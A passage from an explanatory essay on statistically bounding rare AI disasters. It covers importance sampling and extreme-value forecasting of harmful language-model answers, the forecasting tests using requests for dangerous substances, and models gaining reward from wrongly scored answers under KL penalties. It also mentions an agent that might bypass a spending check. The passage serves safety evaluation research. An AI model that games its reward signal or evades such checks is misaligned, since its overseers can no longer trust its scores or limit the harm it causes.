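Every real loss has a ceiling in principle, because nobody can lose more than exists. If the evaluator sets the ceiling at $1 quadrillion, a generous estimate of the world's total wealth, then after 10,000 episodes without any loss, no valid method that relies only on this ceiling can give an upper limit on the average loss below about $690 billion per episode. Lowering the limit to $1 would take at least 6.9 quadrillion episodes. The ceiling also depends on the price the evaluator puts on human lives.

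A company's losses may have a much lower ceiling because bankruptcy ends its liability. But as with a liability contract, a guarantee based on that ceiling does not cover harm to others.

### Bounding the probability of the disaster

Bounding the probability of the disaster requires no upper limit on the loss and no bound on its moments, but a direct test still takes 69 billion episodes. The test can be far shorter if the disaster is divided into steps. Suppose it happens only if three safeguards fail in the same episode. If they fail independently, and each fails in at most 1 of 2,154 episodes, the probability that all three fail is at most 1 in 10 billion. Testing each safeguard for about 17,200 episodes without a failure would show that the individual failure rates are low enough, with δ divided among the three tests.

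The saving depends entirely on the safeguards failing independently. If a situation that arises once in 100,000 episodes makes all three fail, the disaster adds $100,000 to the average loss per episode, and there is about a 60% chance that none of the three tests includes that situation. Littlewood and Strigini report that programs written by separate teams fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one program fail is more likely to make another fail. Butler and Finelli add that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, for the same reason that they cannot measure the rates.

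Importance sampling shortens the test by deliberately making the event more common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to a particular query. This probability can be low but far from negligible. When Llama-3.1-8B gave a single answer to each of 313 harmful queries, choosing the most probable token at each step, only 1.6% of the answers were harmful. With 10,000 random answers per query, 74% of the queries produced at least one harmful answer.

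Their method shifts the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. They sample from this altered model and use importance weights to correct for the change, which gives an unbiased estimate of the original model's probability of harm. To keep the weights moderate, they can mix the two models at each token and return to the original model after the first few tokens. For most queries, estimates from 1,000 weighted samples agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones, and they report estimating probabilities of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples.

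Accurate estimates in these tests do not provide a guaranteed upper limit. If the original model has a share α in the mixture for t tokens, no weight can exceed (1/α)ᵗ, which is 1,024 for α = 1/2 and t = 10. If 500 samples contain no harmful answer, an upper limit based only on this maximum weight cannot be below 1,024 × 6.9/500, or about 14, which is vacuous because a probability cannot exceed 1. The sample could miss the particular kind of harmful answer that the original model gives, because the altered model may rarely give it.

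### Extrapolating to rarer events

Extreme-value theory describes how the largest values in a sample grow with the sample size. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use it in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict what a model will do over many more queries than its developers can test. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the probability p that the model responds to it with a given harmful behavior, instead of recording only whether one answer was harmful. A query can then provide information about the risk even if the behavior never occurs in the test.

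Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They assume that for high scores the logarithm of the fraction of queries above ψ is close to a straight line, aψ + b. This is how the tail of a Gumbel distribution behaves, one of the three forms that extreme values can approach under fairly general conditions. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The score Q that one query in n exceeds satisfies

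ln(1/n) = aQ + b

So −ln p for that query falls as a power of n. Suppose −ln p is 20 for the top query in 100 (a probability of 2 in a billion) and 10 for the top query in 1,000 (1 in 22,000). The line then predicts 5 for the top query in 10,000 (0.7%) and 2.5 for the top query in 100,000 (8%). A behavior that seems absent in a small test can become likely in a large deployment.

The method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000. Its forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error in the base-10 logarithm was 1.7, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4, or a factor of about 250, for a simpler method that fitted a Gaussian distribution to all the scores. The forecasts based on the highest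 scores were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

These forecasts are useful, but a limit that is too low a third of the time is far from a guarantee with δ = 0.001. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, and they note that fitting only ten scores makes the results sensitive to the particular queries in the test. They also assume that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries. This assumption matters because even harmless-looking changes in wording can change a query's probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, as Angell and colleagues found. They also applied extreme-value theory to their own estimates and report accurate predictions of average and worst-case harm on new queries.

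Extrapolation also assumes that the disaster belongs to the same tail as the events in the test. In the earlier system, the rare $100 million loss has a different cause from the other losses, so they contain no information about it. Those other losses are spread evenly between $0 and $100. When a sample of 10,000 misses the rare loss, its ten highest losses are all within about 10 cents of $100, and a tail fitted to them ends near $100.

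### Staying close to a tested system

A developer might hope to avoid testing a new system from scratch by keeping it close to one with a good record. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, includes such a safeguard. Developers train a reward model on human judgments to score answers, then train the language model to score higher, with a penalty on its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a base model. If P is the new model's distribution over answers and Q is the base model's, the KL divergence is the average of ln(P/Q) over answers from the new model.

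Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. For any heavy-tailed distribution Q, there are distributions with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from Q. To construct one, raise the probability of a score above t to c/t. This raises the mean by about c or more, while the divergence is roughly

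(c/t)·ln((c/t)/Q(score > t))

For a Pareto score with tail index 3 and a smallest value of 1, raising the mean by at least 10 this way requires a KL divergence from the base model of about 0.15 at t = 1,000 and only 0.0003 at t = 1 million. For an exponentially distributed score with mean 1, the divergence stays close to 10, because the logarithm grows as fast as t. With a heavy-tailed score, a model can therefore get a very large reward from rare, wrongly scored answers while being no more useful than the base model. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

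The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, and usefulness is itself light-tailed but has no maximum, weakening the penalty lets usefulness grow without limit. The reward models they tested appeared mostly light-tailed. They searched for answers with unusually high scores, and calculated that giving the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would add 13.35 to the KL divergence but less than 0.03 to the average reward. A bounded reward prevents the failure. Clipping a reward is safer than clipping a loss, because it limits how much credit the model can get from an error, whereas clipping a loss hides part of the harm.

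The same mathematics applies to losses. Suppose a base system loses $10 billion in an episode with probability 10⁻¹⁶, and a new system raises this probability to 10⁻⁶ but otherwise behaves identically. The KL divergence between the two systems is only about 0.00002, but the average loss rises by $10,000 per episode.

Zhang and colleagues replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large probability ratios. The order-2 Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the average of (P/Q)² over the base system's outcomes, about 9.2 in the example. They prove that bounding a Rényi divergence bounds the gain in average reward when the base model's reward is sub-Weibull. This assumption allows some heavy tails but excludes Pareto tails.

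For losses with a finite variance, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a similar bound. If D₂ is the divergence of order 2 and σ is the base system's standard deviation, the two average losses differ by at most

σ·√(exp(D₂) − 1)

With σ = $100 and D₂ = 0.01, the difference is at most $10. The developer must still justify the limit on σ, so the guarantee depends on an assumption about rare disasters in the base system rather than the new one.

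Zhang and colleagues made the reward heavy-tailed by raising it to a power between 6 and 10. Under the KL penalty, the score from a separate, stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as training continued. Under Rényi penalties it rose and levelled off. They saw a similar difference when the model searched for token sequences that exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The evidence is limited because they used a second reward model in place of human judgment. They also multiplied every divergence by the same constant. A Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty overall.

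### Proof from a model of the world

A proof can cover events that no sample contains. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) propose combining three components. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier may produce a proof that no violation can occur or an upper bound on the probability of one. The world model doesn't have to describe everything, but it should include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where it is uncertain, include too many possibilities rather than too few.

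Littlewood and Strigini had already raised the main objection in 1993, which is that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, and the real product may differ from that description. Suppose a proof limits the probability of the $10 billion loss to 10⁻¹² per episode if the world model is right, and experts think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model omits something important. The overall probability is then limited only to about 1 in 1,000, and the expected loss to about $10 million per episode. Showing that the chance of such an omission is below 1 in 10 billion is as hard as the original problem.

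A world model that deliberately overstates what could go wrong reduces this risk, much as a bridge designer allows for more weight than the bridge should ever carry. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that software often has no measurable equivalent of weight, so it is unclear how much to overstate or in which direction. Proofs can contain mistakes, and a mistaken proof leaves the true failure rate completely unknown. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no problem where this had happened.

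A narrower proof can still be useful if it establishes the upper limit on the loss that statistical methods need. Suppose a payment system blocks an AI agent from spending more than $1,000 in one episode, and a proof shows that the agent cannot bypass this check. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of $19.50 on the average amount spent after 10,000 episodes, with no assumption about the tail. The evaluator has to establish that the check works as described, which is a much smaller task than modelling everything the agent could do. The guarantee covers only money spent through that payment system, so an agent could cause a $10 billion accident by other means without violating it.
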